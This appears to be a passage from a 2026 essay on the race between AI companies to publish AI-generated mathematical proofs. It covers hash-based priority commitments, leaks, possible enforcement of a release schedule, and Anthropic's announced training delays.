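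Anthropic published a proof on November 23, and 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports the gap of about four hours before OpenAI published another. Leaving out constants in the exponents, the two companies proved that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

Anthropic: n to the power (log n)^(1/3)

OpenAI: n to the power (log n)^(1/4).

When log n is 10,000, the powers are about 21.5 and 10. Both keep growing, so either proof rules out every fixed power of n, but Anthropic's result is stronger.

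Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says the methods looked similar, while 张 reports differences at some key steps. miho (2026), in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, describes the proofs as independent. OpenAI's paper also came with a formal proof, and formalizing Navier–Stokes had taken 17 hours, so OpenAI had probably finished most of its work before Anthropic published. If so, the two companies held the same result at the same time. If OpenAI had planned to wait, it dropped the plan within an afternoon.

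Anthropic and OpenAI had also announced the same result on the same day four weeks earlier. On October 26, both said their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's formal proof covered a weaker theorem than the one it had announced. Haste may explain the gap, and a few more weeks might have closed it.

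Coming second had some value in November, because Aaronson's post covered both proofs of VP ≠ VNP. But even if second place earned 4 points instead of 0 in the earlier game, each company would do better by publishing immediately.

### Proving priority without publishing

A company would have less reason to hurry if it could prove that it had a result without showing the proof. A standard cryptographic method for this uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "abc" into 64 characters that begin `ba7816bf`. Anyone can calculate a file's fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown proof from its fingerprint or to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

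The company would add a long random string to the file containing its paper and Lean proof, so that nobody could test guesses about the contents. It would then post the file's fingerprint in a public place that records the date. A year later it would release the file, including the random string, and anyone could recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matched.

Suppose mathematicians gave the credit to whoever posted the first valid fingerprint. If A had posted one before B, B could no longer win the 10 points by publishing early, so B might as well wait and get the 2 points for a better paper. But newspapers and investors would also have to accept the rule. Otherwise B could still publish first and get most of the attention.

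Isaac Newton tried something similar. Gamburd recounts that Newton sent Gottfried Leibniz his method of fluxions, an early form of calculus, as an anagram of a Latin sentence. This let him make a claim to the method without revealing it. The two men's supporters still fought bitterly over priority, partly because an early date for Newton didn't show whether Leibniz had found calculus independently.

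A fingerprint would have had the same limitation in September. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have used one to prove that they had their Euler result by August 22, but OpenAI already accepts that they had it first. The two sides disagree about how OpenAI arrived at its own proof. A fingerprint also doesn't show which model wrote a file. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) describes a tool Anthropic has released for proving which model produced an answer, but even that tool wouldn't show what the model had learned from other people's drafts.

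Companies could also abuse the system. A company could post fingerprints for a thousand unfinished arguments and later reveal only those that turned out to be useful, or it could secure priority and never publish the proof. The rules would therefore need to require a complete formal proof and cancel any claim whose proof the company didn't reveal within, say, a year.

The company would also have to decide whether to name the theorem. If it did, competitors would know what to work on, and OpenAI started its September effort with much less information than that. If it didn't, other researchers could spend the year on a problem that somebody had already solved.

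Computer scientists know the method well, so someone has quite possibly proposed it for AI-generated proofs, but it doesn't seem to have come up much in the public debate about them.

### Leaks, public models and outsiders

Fingerprints can protect credit but can't keep a result secret. On November 27, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that he had specific information that AI companies would soon release a major theoretical result about breaking codes. Anthropic published its papers on lattice cryptography three days later. Aaronson also took vaguer rumors seriously because many earlier ones about the companies' mathematics had turned out to be correct. Buckmaster says the September rumor came back to him through a colleague who had heard it from an analyst in Britain. A company withholding hundreds of theorems would have to prevent such rumors for years.

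Employees can also publish results themselves. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a note on a personal website, linked in Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A schedule that covered only official releases would miss work like this, so companies would also have to restrict what their researchers do with internal models.

Other people can use public models to find the same proofs a company is holding back. On the day of the two VP ≠ VNP releases, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Researchers had wanted such an algorithm for decades,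 and Aaronson says Dana Moshkovitz had spent about two years on the problem. The three credited the main ideas to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, and checked and simplified the argument themselves. A company holding the same algorithm until 2028 would have lost priority that day.

Two academic teams can also solve the same problem at the same time. In July, Seyoon Ragavan submitted a solution to a problem in quantum encryption on the same day as Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai. Both teams credited the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas, according to Scientific American. One of Ananth's doctoral students had received Ragavan's draft that afternoon and then heard about the second proof in a meeting. He put the two groups in touch, according to UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* (2026). Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same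 institute earlier that month, which makes the coincidence less surprising. Neither team was repeating a proof that a company had withheld, but their timing suggests that a new public model can make a problem solvable for many people at once.

A commenter under Aaronson's November post described a website where visitors contribute money and AI agents to a joint search for a proof of P ≠ NP. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would not bind these contributors.

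A schedule could delay a result only until a public model could produce it. That might take many months for problems that only the largest internal efforts can solve, but just weeks for ordinary research questions.

### Who could enforce a schedule

Each company controls what it publishes, so the companies could adopt a slow schedule immediately. They might need advice about competition law, since rivals would be agreeing on when to release their work. They would also need an outsider to check for cheating, perhaps an auditor with access to their lists of withheld results.

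AGMAI can only advise. OpenAI cited its advice in October, but the company had little reason to resist a request to publish quickly. A request to wait a year would be a much harder test of whether it follows that advice.

Journals can't stop a company from posting a proof on GitHub. Their most useful power might be over who gets credit for a discovery. If the leading journals agreed to treat the date of a valid fingerprint as the date of discovery, companies would have a reason to use fingerprints.

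Funders can attach conditions to grants and prizes, but these matter far more to academics than to companies. The Clay Mathematics Institute already requires at least two years to pass after publication before it considers a solution for its million-dollar prize, which delays the prize money but not the release of the proof. OpenAI spent more than the prize is worth and said it did not intend to claim it.

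One commenter under Woit's post thought mathematicians had no leverage, because even a complete academic boycott would cost the companies little revenue. Another disagreed, asking who would buy research tools from a company that might spend tens of millions of dollars competing with its own customers. This second kind of pressure seems more promising, since Buckmaster was paying OpenAI for the tools he used. But it would mainly push companies to avoid their customers' projects, which they could do without delaying any of their own results.

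Only governments could compel every company within their borders to wait. In the United States, a law delaying the publication of theorems would probably be challenged on free-speech grounds. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over rules that required a license to publish encryption software abroad. A panel of federal judges sided with him in 1999. The court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it did. Officials had argued that encryption affected national security, which would be harder to argue about a theorem on infinite groups. Companies abroad could also publish the theorem anyway.

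### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

Companies sometimes slow down voluntarily. On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was delaying its next round of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

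The training delay probably has a small effect, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that Amodei's essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. The group thinks that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown.

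The 14-day wait applies to every new frontier model, so its effects can add up. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate that such a wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

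Anthropic's announcement is some evidence that a company can slow down alone without investors immediately penalizing it. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. But delaying a theorem is riskier than delaying a model, which a company can still sell six weeks later. Somebody else may publish the theorem in that time, and for VP ≠ VNP even a 14-day delay would have been far too long.

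Amodei's reasons also apply to models but not to most theorems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues for improving models more slowly so that work on preventing harms can keep up, such as people losing control of AI systems or criminals using them for cyberattacks or bioterrorism. A more capable model could increase those risks, but a proof about the permanent of a matrix would do so only if it helped somebody build such a model or break a security system. Delaying models might still help mathematicians a little, because it would slow the production of proofs as well as their release. Anthropic has not applied the same caution to publishing mathematics. It released its proof of VP ≠ VNP a week before Amodei's announcement, and its four papers on lattice cryptography on the day of the announcement.
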